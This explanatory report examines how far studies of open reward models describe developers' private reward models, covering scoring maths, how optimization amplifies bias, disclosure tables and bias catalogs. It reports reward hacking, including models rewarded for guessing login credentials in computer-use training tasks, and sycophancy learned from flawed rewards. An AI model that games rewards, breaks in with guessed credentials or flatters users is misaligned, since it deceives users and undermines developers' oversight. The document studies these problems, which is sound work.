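# How well studies of open reward models describe the private reward models of AI developers

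## Reward models and what outsiders can see of them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number rating the answer. To train a chatbot, developers have it write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, such as one that agrees with a mistaken user, the chatbot can learn to give that kind of answer more often.

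Researchers have documented many such errors, mostly in reward models that anyone can download. People who read these papers usually care about the private reward model behind a leading chatbot. If researchers tested only other models, their finding that reward models favor agreement cannot by itself establish whether the private one does too. How strongly the finding counts as evidence about the private model depends on where a reward model's scores come from and on what the developer does with them.

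### From pairwise judgments to a score

Reward models are usually trained on a large set of comparisons. In each comparison, a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), a public release of code and data from an early project on summarizing Reddit posts, contains 64,832 comparisons. One record includes a post about a car accident, two candidate summaries, the rater's choice, a code that identifies the rater, and a confidence rating.

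To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the original form: each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e raised to a score r, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

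If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Only the difference between scores matters, so raw scores from different reward models cannot be compared. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under the model.

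This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for a choice from bad ones. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting score for the longer answer is about 0.4 higher, because σ(0.4) is about 0.6.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model's learned scores will, on average, favor agreement over correction. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described here. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user where correction is called for.) If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters, the result depends on the average log-odds that they prefer agreement, not on the share of comparisons agreement wins, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. For example, one agreeing answer might be compared with ten equally common corrections. Raters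 favor agreement 60 to 40 over nine of them, but favor the tenth, a very good one, 99 to 1. Agreement gets 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds are slightly below zero, so the average correction scores higher. Even a solid finding that raters lean toward agreement therefore does not show which way their reward model leans.

### From a score to a habit

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used values of N up to 2,048.

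Reinforcement learning does change the language model. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes answers, receives scores, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Left to maximize the score alone, it may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and so developers usually subtract a penalty. In words, the policy maximizes its average score minus β times its distance from the reference model, the version from which reinforcement learning started. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: how much more probable the policy makes its own answers than the reference model did, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over those answers. A small β lets the policy travel far in pursuit of score. (Notation differs between papers. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

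Either method can turn a small bias into a large one. Suppose half of a policy's answers agree with a mistaken user and half correct the mistake. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for corrections and from 0.1 to 1.1 for agreeing answers. The highest-scoring of 4 answers then agrees with the user 59% of the time, rising to 78% with 16 answers and 98% with 64. This happens because only agreeing answers can score above 1, and drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one will.

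Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the effect of the average score. They also show that optimization barely amplifies sycophancy when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. To see how often reward models favor agreeing answers, they took factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with open reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. With the same reward model, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts as N grew, and less sycophantic on the others.

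*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports an OpenAI experiment on how optimization affects overall quality. Human labels were too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, as the "gold" standard in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels and optimized policies against the proxies. As optimization went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. A KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early, although the team warned that this result could depend on their settings. Lambert describes a similar pattern that recurs in RLHF training runs, in which the training reward keeps climbing after other evaluations have started to decline.

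Private reward models may well be trained on more preference data, and used to train larger policies, than the reward models in that experiment, which tested the effects of both. More preference data reduced the damage, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. Policy size made little difference in their runs, which compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a language model of 550 billion parameters, says that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly a smaller or less capable one. NVIDIA's engineers observed this during training and not in a controlled comparison, but they were working at a scale far closer to that of leading developers.

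Two developers with identical reward models would get different chatbots if one optimized harder, so the gap that a bias study measures in a reward model is not the size of the habit in a finished chatbot.

### Five levels of access

How much of this an outsider can check depends on what the developer shares. The levels of access below run roughly from most to least revealing.

A researcher who has a reward model's weights can run it on any input, as often as the hardware allows, and examine its internals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000.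 The rankings differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The researchers then extended the search to longer answers with a method that follows the model's gradients, which requires the weights. With the weights, a researcher can also do a full training run against the reward model to see which habits a policy acquires.

The next most useful kind of access is the ability to get scores for inputs of one's choice. In October 2024 NVIDIA offered its Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward through a hosted interface as well as for download. A researcher can use such an interface to compare the scores of two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, which is enough for many bias tests. It would also be enough for Shapira and colleagues' measurement of agreement and for best-of-N sampling from any open language model. A researcher with only this access cannot examine the reward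 model's internal workings.

Anyone can use OpenAI's training data of 64,832 summary comparisons to test whether raters preferred longer summaries, see how much individual raters differed by using the rater codes, or train a new reward model. But they can only infer what OpenAI's own reward model learned from the same data, because that also depends on the base model and the details of training.

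Outsiders can also read written descriptions, such as the account OpenAI published in 2025 of a regression in its chatbot's behavior. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI attributed the regression to putting too much weight on short-term preference signals in training. Outsiders can check whether such an account fits the published studies, and this one does. But they cannot use it to measure how large the bias was or to look for biases that the developer did not mention.

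Finally, outsiders can test the finished chatbot. In a 2023 Interconnects newsletter post, *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, Lambert pointed to research on how ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice sways its users, and guessed that the reward model was inconsistent in the same way. That may be true, but outsiders who test only the chatbot cannot separate the reward model's effect from the effects of the base model or the other signals that developers mix into the reward.

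*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and analyze its outputs, and white-box access as access to its weights, activations and architecture. It adds "outside-the-box" access for material such as training data, documentation and logs, and notes that third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. These standard auditing terms can mislead here because black-box access to a chatbot gives no access to its reward model, which fits most naturally in the outside-the-box category.

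More access does not always improve an audit much. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the response to one input as the response to another. None of the audited systems was a reward model, but measuring a bias in scores looks more like the first task than the second, so a scoring interface with a generous query limit might provide most of what an auditor needs.

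### Who has released a reward model

OpenAI's 2020 release included a trained reward model that anyone with a suitable graphics card could run, though it judged only summaries. Developers of the chatbots that followed did not release their reward models. By 2023, Lambert was calling the reward model the only part of the RLHF pipeline to which outsiders had never had substantive access. Academic groups and smaller companies began releasing reward models of their own, helped by RewardBench, the first benchmark and public leaderboard for reward models. The bias studies focused on the models these groups and companies released.

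NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, had both released reward models by June 2025, when Christian and colleagues wrote that "to date no major industry or nonprofit lab has openly released a reward model". NVIDIA had released one with open weights a year earlier, under a license that allows modification and redistribution, according to the page for its *Nemotron-4 340B*. Ai2 had released *OLMo 2 1124 7B RM* and several reward models in its Tulu series, one of which was used for reinforcement learning, according to the *Model Card for Llama 3.1 Tulu V2 8B RM*. The statement by Christian and colleagues is therefore wrong if taken literally. It is more accurate if it refers only to Meta, Mistral and Google, whose open language models are listed just before it, because those companies had not released the reward models behind them.

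The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 4 340B Reward* lists only general purposes, such as producing synthetic data. Since December 2025, however, NVIDIA has released open production reward models and named the language model that each one helped to train. The first was for Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA, 2025), followed by *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* for Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA, 2026) and, in June 2026, one for Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026).

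| Released | Reward model | Developer | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Summarization reward model | OpenAI | Scoring summaries |
| June 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | NVIDIA | Synthetic data; reinforcement learning from AI feedback |
| October 2024 | Llama 3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | RLHF in general |
| November 2024 | OLMo 2 1124 7B RM | Ai2 | Part of the OLMo 2 family |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM | NVIDIA | RLHF of Nemotron 3 Nano |
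| March 2026 | Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 | NVIDIA | RLHF of Nemotron 3 Super |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra GenRM | NVIDIA | RLHF of Nemotron 3 Ultra |

The three newest are generative reward models ("GenRM"), a different type from the scorers described above. A GenRM is a language model that reads a conversation with two candidate answers, reasons in writing, and then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. NVIDIA also names part of the preference data for the March model, including two public collections, and plans to release the data for the June model.

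Chinese developers have also released reward models. The 27 public reward models and preference-trained policies in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) include InternLM2-20B-Reward, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and WorldPM-72B, from Alibaba's Qwen team.

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have released the reward model behind any current chatbot. A researcher with sixteen NVIDIA H100 processors can check whether the reward model that helped to train Nemotron 3 Ultra has a bias reported in a published study. Outsiders have to infer what the reward models for GPT, Claude and Gemini are like from other models, from what the developers write, and from how the chatbots behave.

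## What a production reward is made of

Most published bias findings concern a single reward model. A chatbot's habits come from its production reward, meaning everything that scored its answers during training, and large developers rarely use just one model for this. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's practice. The company first fine-tunes a model on example answers, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published behavior guidelines (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. OpenAI says the signals it chooses and their relative weights shape the model's behavior.

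Open reward models favor agreement, but whether a private developer's reward does too depends on which of its signals share that bias and how much weight the developer gives them. Developers have published a fair amount about which signals they use, but very little about how much weight they give each one.

### The components

Researchers who study bias in reward models mostly examine models trained on raters' choices, which developers still use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes one at Meta. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the Bradley-Terry formula, on expert annotators' pairwise judgments of conversation, instruction following and reasoning. The data closely resembled what Meta had used for Llama 3's main reward model.

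*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a different Meta preference model, for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, rather than how helpful or accurate. The team also filtered the comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length and number of emoji, so that the model would not learn to reward length or emoji. A finding that open reward models prefer long answers is therefore weak evidence about a model built this way, and an outsider would not know about the filtering if Meta had not published it.

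User feedback is another source of reward. Users give a heart emoji to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a smaller network to predict the chance that an answer would get one. Nie and colleagues tried predicting five kinds of user behavior, including whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They kept the predictors for continuing and for a thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. They wrote that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning was still an open question. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

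Models of user feedback also have biases. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so Meta's heart model sometimes marked down correct refusals. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When Han and colleagues gave the heart model a large weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations it said goodbye on every turn. Someone cataloging the biases of paid annotators would have had no particular reason to look for a bias toward goodbyes.

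Developers also use AI judges, often with rubrics that break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model grades the answer on each criterion, and the developer combines the grades into a single number. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks with no single correct answer but makes the reward depend heavily on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on four leading Chinese models: Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. DeepSeek uses a generative reward model, the type that NVIDIA has released, for tasks that are hard to verify. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes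 a reward that combines a model of human preferences with a "critic", a prompted model that grades answers against set rubrics.

For mathematics and code, a developer can often check the answer automatically, by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) calls such rewards reliable where the outcome is checkable, and contrasts them with preference-based reward models, which apply more broadly but can be opaque. Such rewards can still be flawed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), Anthropic reported that a small fraction of its computer-use training tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, and rewarded models that guessed common credentials. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half either rewarded some kind of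 hack or left room for one, and removed those from future training runs.

Finally, a developer can reward a particular feature directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) mentions a reward meant only to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi in connection with rewards for style, consistency and length. These rewards matter to anyone applying a bias study, because a developer that knows its preference model favors long answers can penalize length separately.

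### What developers disclose

The table compares these disclosures. The entries for Chinese developers draw mainly on the two papers about rubrics and on Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025), which lists rule-based rewards, a model that grades against reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences. "Not mentioned" means that the published accounts of training discussed here don't mention the component, but the developer may still use it.

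| Component | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Chinese open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-preference reward model | A "primary reward signal" of unstated makeup | Crowd workers select preferred answers; no reward model named | Yes | Yes, with base model and training formula | Yes for Qwen3 |
| AI judges or rubrics | Safety score based on a written policy (GPT-5) | Some graders may be language models | Prompted critic with rubrics | Not among the three reward models in Han and colleagues' paper | Rubric-like criteria for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 |
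| Automatic checks | Correctness is a stated aim | Some graders may be deterministic | Verifiable rewards | Not among the same three | Yes for Qwen3 |
| User feedback | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down (April 2025) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Heart reactions; continuing the chat; thumbs-up | Not mentioned |
| Rewards for particular features | Nerdy personality | New environments to discourage hacking | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Style, consistency or length (Xiaomi) |
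| Main omissions | Weights; the components for GPT-6 Astra | Reward models and weights | Weights | The reward models and their data | Accounts often partial |

Meta is unusual in having published its reward weights. Han and colleagues used 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. But these weights come from an experiment, which Meta ran on live users with at least a million prompts for each version, and Meta may use different weights in its other models.

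OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about its rewards, but the details are scattered across method papers and explanations of things that went wrong. Its routine documents contain much less. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning but names no reward components. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits part of the model's better alignment to changes in grading during reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe them in that overview. This makes it hard to tell whether older disclosures still apply. The card still measures "safe completions", the approach that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, so OpenAI probably still uses it, but the formula it published in 2025 may have changed.

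Anthropic's card is far longer and openly describes what went wrong in training. Its short account of the training process gives the aim, an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, but does not say what scored the answers. The reference to graders that may be language models or "deterministic" comes from a passage on how often the model reasons about being graded. That passage shows that both kinds of grader are possible in Anthropic's training, but not how much each contributes.

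This problem also applies to open-weight developers. Someone who downloads GLM-5 or DeepSeek-V4 gets only the policy. The download leaves out the reward model, which is a separate network, and any separate judges, along with their rubrics and weights. If a developer used the chat model as its own judge, the download would include the judge, but an outsider would still need the rubric to reproduce its grades.

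### Why a biased component need not bias the total

The simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the score from component i and wᵢ is its weight. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the reward favors A if

R(A) − R(B) = Σ wᵢ [rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)]

is positive. A bias study measures one of the differences inside the brackets. The policy learns from the sum.

In an invented example, a reward has two components, a primary signal and a user-feedback signal. A user has made a mistake. An answer that corrects the mistake scores 0 on both components. An answer that agrees with it scores −1.0 on the primary signal and +0.8 on user feedback.

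| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.70 + 0.24 = −0.46 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.40 + 0.48 = +0.08 |

Training discourages agreement with the weights in the top row and encourages it with those in the bottom row, even though neither component changes. Training starts to encourage agreement when the weight on user feedback passes 5/9, or about 0.56. A researcher who could test only the user-feedback model would find a strong bias toward agreement under both settings, and would be wrong about the overall direction for the top row. Testing only the primary signal would give the wrong direction for the bottom row.

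Knowing the weights would not quite be enough either, because reward scores have no natural unit. If the user-feedback model spread its scores over three times the range, the agreeing answer would get +2.4 from it, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give that answer a combined score of +0.02 instead of −0.46. A published weight of 0.3 means little unless the developer also explains how it put the scores on a common scale.

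The sum can also differ by type of prompt. If a developer adds an automatic check with a weight of 0.2 that scores a wrong answer one point below a right one, the reward for agreeing in the bottom row drops from +0.08 to −0.12. But the check works only on answers that can be verified automatically, such as arithmetic or code. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the reward stays at +0.08. Training on this reward could therefore produce a chatbot that corrects users' arithmetic but flatters them when they ask about their relationships.

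Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally in *From Constitutions to Control* that changing only the weights on a reward's grading criteria changes the trained model's behavior. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 grading criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model graded candidate answers on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the grades. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring candidate, then fine-tuned a model on the selected answers. They kept the prompts, candidates and training procedure the same between runs and changed only the weights.

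Shifting weight from liberal to conservative argumentation moved all three tested models toward conservative answers, including on political topics left out of training. A larger weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful and also more harmful. The direction of these effects probably carries over to a leading developer's models, but their size may not, because the tested models had between 12 and 20 billion parameters and were trained by selection followed by fine-tuning, not full reinforcement learning.

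### Rewards that are not simple sums

Two of the best-documented production rewards do not fit the formula exactly, and the differences affect what happens to a bias.

For safety-related prompts, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward as r = h · s, where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or, where that would be unsafe, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives.

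A weighted sum with 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety gives a fully helpful but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) a score of 0.70 and a safe but not very helpful refusal (h = 0.2, s = 1) a score of 0.44. Multiplying h by s instead gives the dangerous answer 0 and the refusal 0.2, so the refusal scores higher. If the helpfulness model overrates flattering answers by 0.2, the product rises by the full 0.2 when the answer is perfectly safe, by 0.1 when s is 0.5, and not at all when s is 0. Multiplying by safety therefore reduces a helpfulness bias in unsafe answers but leaves it unchanged in harmless flattery, where most sycophancy probably happens.

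Meta's heart experiment also departs from the formula because Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts, so no single answer received a weighted sum of all three scores. The weights determined how strongly each objective influenced the policy overall. The team tried to filter the heart model's bias against correct refusals out of the training data, but this brought only marginal improvements, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract it. But the safety model scored answers to a different set of prompts, so it could offset the bias only if the policy applied what it had learned on those prompts to the rest.

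That worked only in part. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them and the average helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. The team concluded that it had largely maintained safety and helpfulness, which is a generous description of the version with the larger weight. Still, Han and colleagues knew about the bias, measured its effects and chose a weight accordingly. An outsider with only a copy of the heart model could have found the bias, but could not have measured how much of it reached users.

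### Which components the bias studies cover

Studies of open reward models, such as Shapira and colleagues' measurements of agreement, are most relevant to the human-preference component. Meta's helpfulness model is similar to the models they tested. Experimental evidence also suggests that such models inherit their raters' faults. When Gaebler and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on preference labels with a deliberate gender bias, the models largely reproduced it.

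Findings about preference models are less certain to apply to AI judges with rubrics. In the same experiment, a reward built from rubric scores passed on much less of the gender bias, because it could reward only what its criteria measured. But in another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric weights to a language model's rankings, and the resulting reward encouraged sycophancy. They could find and reverse this because each weight belonged to a named criterion. Outsiders can't see the criteria or weights of a private rubric, so a bias found in preference models is at best a reason to suspect the same bias in a judge.

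Automatic checks fail differently from preference models. They don't favor long or flattering answers as such, but they may have loopholes, like the login screens in Anthropic's training tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues, in the words of its subtitle, that post-training is "robust to erroneous rewards". That is less reassuring if the errors all reward the same trick than if they are scattered. A study of preference models can't show how often cheating earns reward in a developer's training. Anthropic estimated that successful cheating earned reward in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's training episodes on a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

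User feedback may be the most important gap. Gaebler and colleagues list many studies of bias in reward models, most of which either target one bias at a time or require the researcher to name the suspect feature in advance. Both approaches would probably miss a preference for goodbyes. Researchers would need many real reactions to real answers to test models of user feedback properly, and the companies that run chatbots hold most of that data.

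## What the published bias studies tested

The reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B held the top score on RewardBench in December 2025. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) sorted RewardBench's answer pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. The model showed little sign of length bias on these pairs, picking the better answer 96.7% of the time when it was longer and 95.7% when it was shorter. But on the hard pairs of another benchmark, RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing length or formatting, the same model was right only 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

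These results are consistent with each other. Answers in RewardBench pairs probably differ enough in quality to outweigh a preference for style, while those in RM-Bench pairs differ more subtly. A reader who knew only one of the two numbers would misjudge this model, and the same can happen with any published bias.

### Matched pairs and sampled answers

The most direct way to measure a bias is to change one feature of an answer and see how the score changes. To study length, structure and jargon, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers. For each question it generated pairs of answers that differed in one feature, then compared how often reward models and people preferred the altered version. It also tested vagueness and sycophancy. Miscalibration, the paper's measure of how far reward models' preferences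 depart from people's, was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for structure. The figure for structure is low because reward models and people both like lists and headings. A study that counts any preference for lists as a bias would report a larger problem.

The same paper tested AI judges, and their judgments also differed from people's, most of all on length and vagueness. This is some of the more useful evidence about private rewards, because developers use such judges too.

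Matched pairs also provide the clearest evidence on expressed confidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Leng and colleagues (2025), who added a stated level of confidence to otherwise identical answers. Reward models gave higher scores to answers with higher stated confidence.

With this design, a rewrite can change more than the intended feature, and researchers find only the biases they think to test. Wang and colleagues (2026), whose audit Lamparth and colleagues summarize, reduced the second problem by automating the search for biases. They examined one model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a strong AI judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, which few researchers would have thought to test, and an invented quotation from a named official.

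Shapira and colleagues took questions from public test sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added either a user's guess or a challenge ("Are you sure?"). They then had a language model write agreeing and corrective answers from scratch. They told it to support the user's stance in the agreeing answers, without ever acknowledging that the stance could be wrong, and to put factual accuracy first in the corrective ones. Agreement was favored on 30 to 40% of prompts overall, and slightly more often after a challenge than after a guess.

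The reward models favored correction on most prompts and agreement on a large minority of factual questions, so "reward models favor agreement" is a poor summary of the result. The percentage of prompts on which agreement won also doesn't measure how strongly the models preferred it, because a narrow win counts the same as a large one.

Shapira and colleagues used three reward models: DeBERTa-v3 (0.4 billion parameters), OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. All three learned from human comparisons, not AI feedback, and needed little enough compute to score 128 answers per prompt. The share of prompts favoring agreement was similar for each, so size made little difference within this range. But the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and they note that deployed systems often use much larger reward models.

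Shapira and colleagues also warn that their two instructions may have changed the style of the answers as well as their position, and they did not control for length or sentiment. The measured preference for agreement could therefore be too high or too low. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 chatbot answers to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the post. If Shapira and colleagues' agreeing answers were also shorter, a reward model's preference for longer answers would have hidden part of its preference for agreement.

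### Correlations and survey opinions

Researchers can also test for bias without controlled pairs by checking whether scores rise with a surface feature such as length. The result depends heavily on which answers they compare. Lamparth and colleagues used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of several hundred prompts. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when answers to all prompts were pooled, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. The smaller number is more relevant to training, since best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both compare answers to the same prompt.

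A researcher also can't tell from a correlation how much of the extra score a long answer deserves. Some long answers are better because they contain more information.

Shinoda and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs of answers in which the better one was known. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The gap was about as large for exclamation marks (90.8% against 71.1%). For GRM, a smaller model built on Gemma 2, the length gap was only 0.6 points. Their figures for bold text are much weaker evidence. Every accuracy they report for pairs in which the better answer had less bold text is either 66.67% or 100%, which suggests there were only about three such pairs.

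None of these designs works for political or moral opinions, where there may be no better answer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with survey respondents instead. The main source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Seven open reward models scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into shares with the softmax formula:

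share of option c = e^(score of c) / sum of e^(score) over all options.

Elle measured how closely these shares matched the shares of people who chose each option, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). Elle also applied this method to PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and found overall matches from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for a model built on Pythia. The choice of reward model affected the match more than the choice of demographic group did.

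The reward models were more consistent in which groups' opinions they matched most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on OpinionQA. They came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. Their rankings were very consistent for income groups (0.91) but almost unrelated for US citizenship (0.05). Telling a reward model which group's views to reflect made little difference. On tests of stereotypes, every model behaved differently from the others. Beaver never chose "unknown" when a question lacked the information to answer it, while the smaller Pythia model nearly always did.

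The consistent ranking of groups across models is the result most likely to hold for a private model, but something other than shared opinions may partly explain it. The softmax shares depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. With two options, a lead of one point gives the favorite 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. A model whose scores are close together will produce nearly even shares, so it will match any evenly divided group. Different reward models could therefore rank the groups similarly partly because some groups are more divided than others.

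Elle's argument that only rankings matter, because reward models with the same rankings would train the same policy, holds for best-of-N sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues point out that with this penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the penalty's weight.

### The catalogs side by side

| Study | Reward models (base models) | Test data | Biases | Main result |
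|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Reward models and AI judges | Altered answers, including to 100 Chatbot Arena questions | Length, structure, jargon, vagueness, sycophancy | Miscalibration above 50% for vagueness and jargon, about 15% for structure |
| Shapira and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B, Beaver-7B (Llama) | Factual questions with a user's guess or challenge | Sycophancy | Agreement scores higher on 30–40% of prompts |
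| Elle | Beaver, Starling, UltraRM, LLM-Blender, DeBERTa, two built on Pythia | OpinionQA, PRISM, and two stereotype tests (BBQ, StereoSet) | Opinions, stereotypes | Match with PRISM respondents from 0.73 to 0.93 |
| Shinoda and colleagues | FsfairX (Llama 3), GRM (Gemma 2), INF (Llama 3.1) | RewardBench, RM-Bench | Length, paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks, bold text | Accuracy 0.6 to 17 points lower when the better answer is shorter |
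| Lamparth and colleagues | Three from Skywork (Llama 3.1, Qwen3), one from Ai2 (Llama 3.1), one from OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | AlpacaEval, GSM8K | Length | Same-prompt correlations from −0.06 to +0.17 on AlpacaEval |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | One from Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Prompts on five synthetic topics | 17 candidate features | 10 rewarded against an AI judge's preference |

The four studies in the middle of the table used 15 different reward models. At least six were built on Llama or its open reproduction, OpenLLaMA, two on Qwen and one on Gemma. All four studies included a Llama-type model, and three included what appears to be the same DeBERTa model. Three of the 15 models came from Skywork, a Chinese developer.

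Work on correcting biases is just as concentrated on a few model families. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 such papers, and in their notes on 11 of them they named a model that the researchers trained or sampled from. For ten of those 11, it was a Llama-type or Gemma model.

None of the 15 reward models was built on GPT or Claude. The one built on Gemma is the closest to a leading private system, because Google develops both Gemma and Gemini. When the same bias appears in several catalogs, it may have been found in the same family of models each time.

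### How leaderboards choose the models

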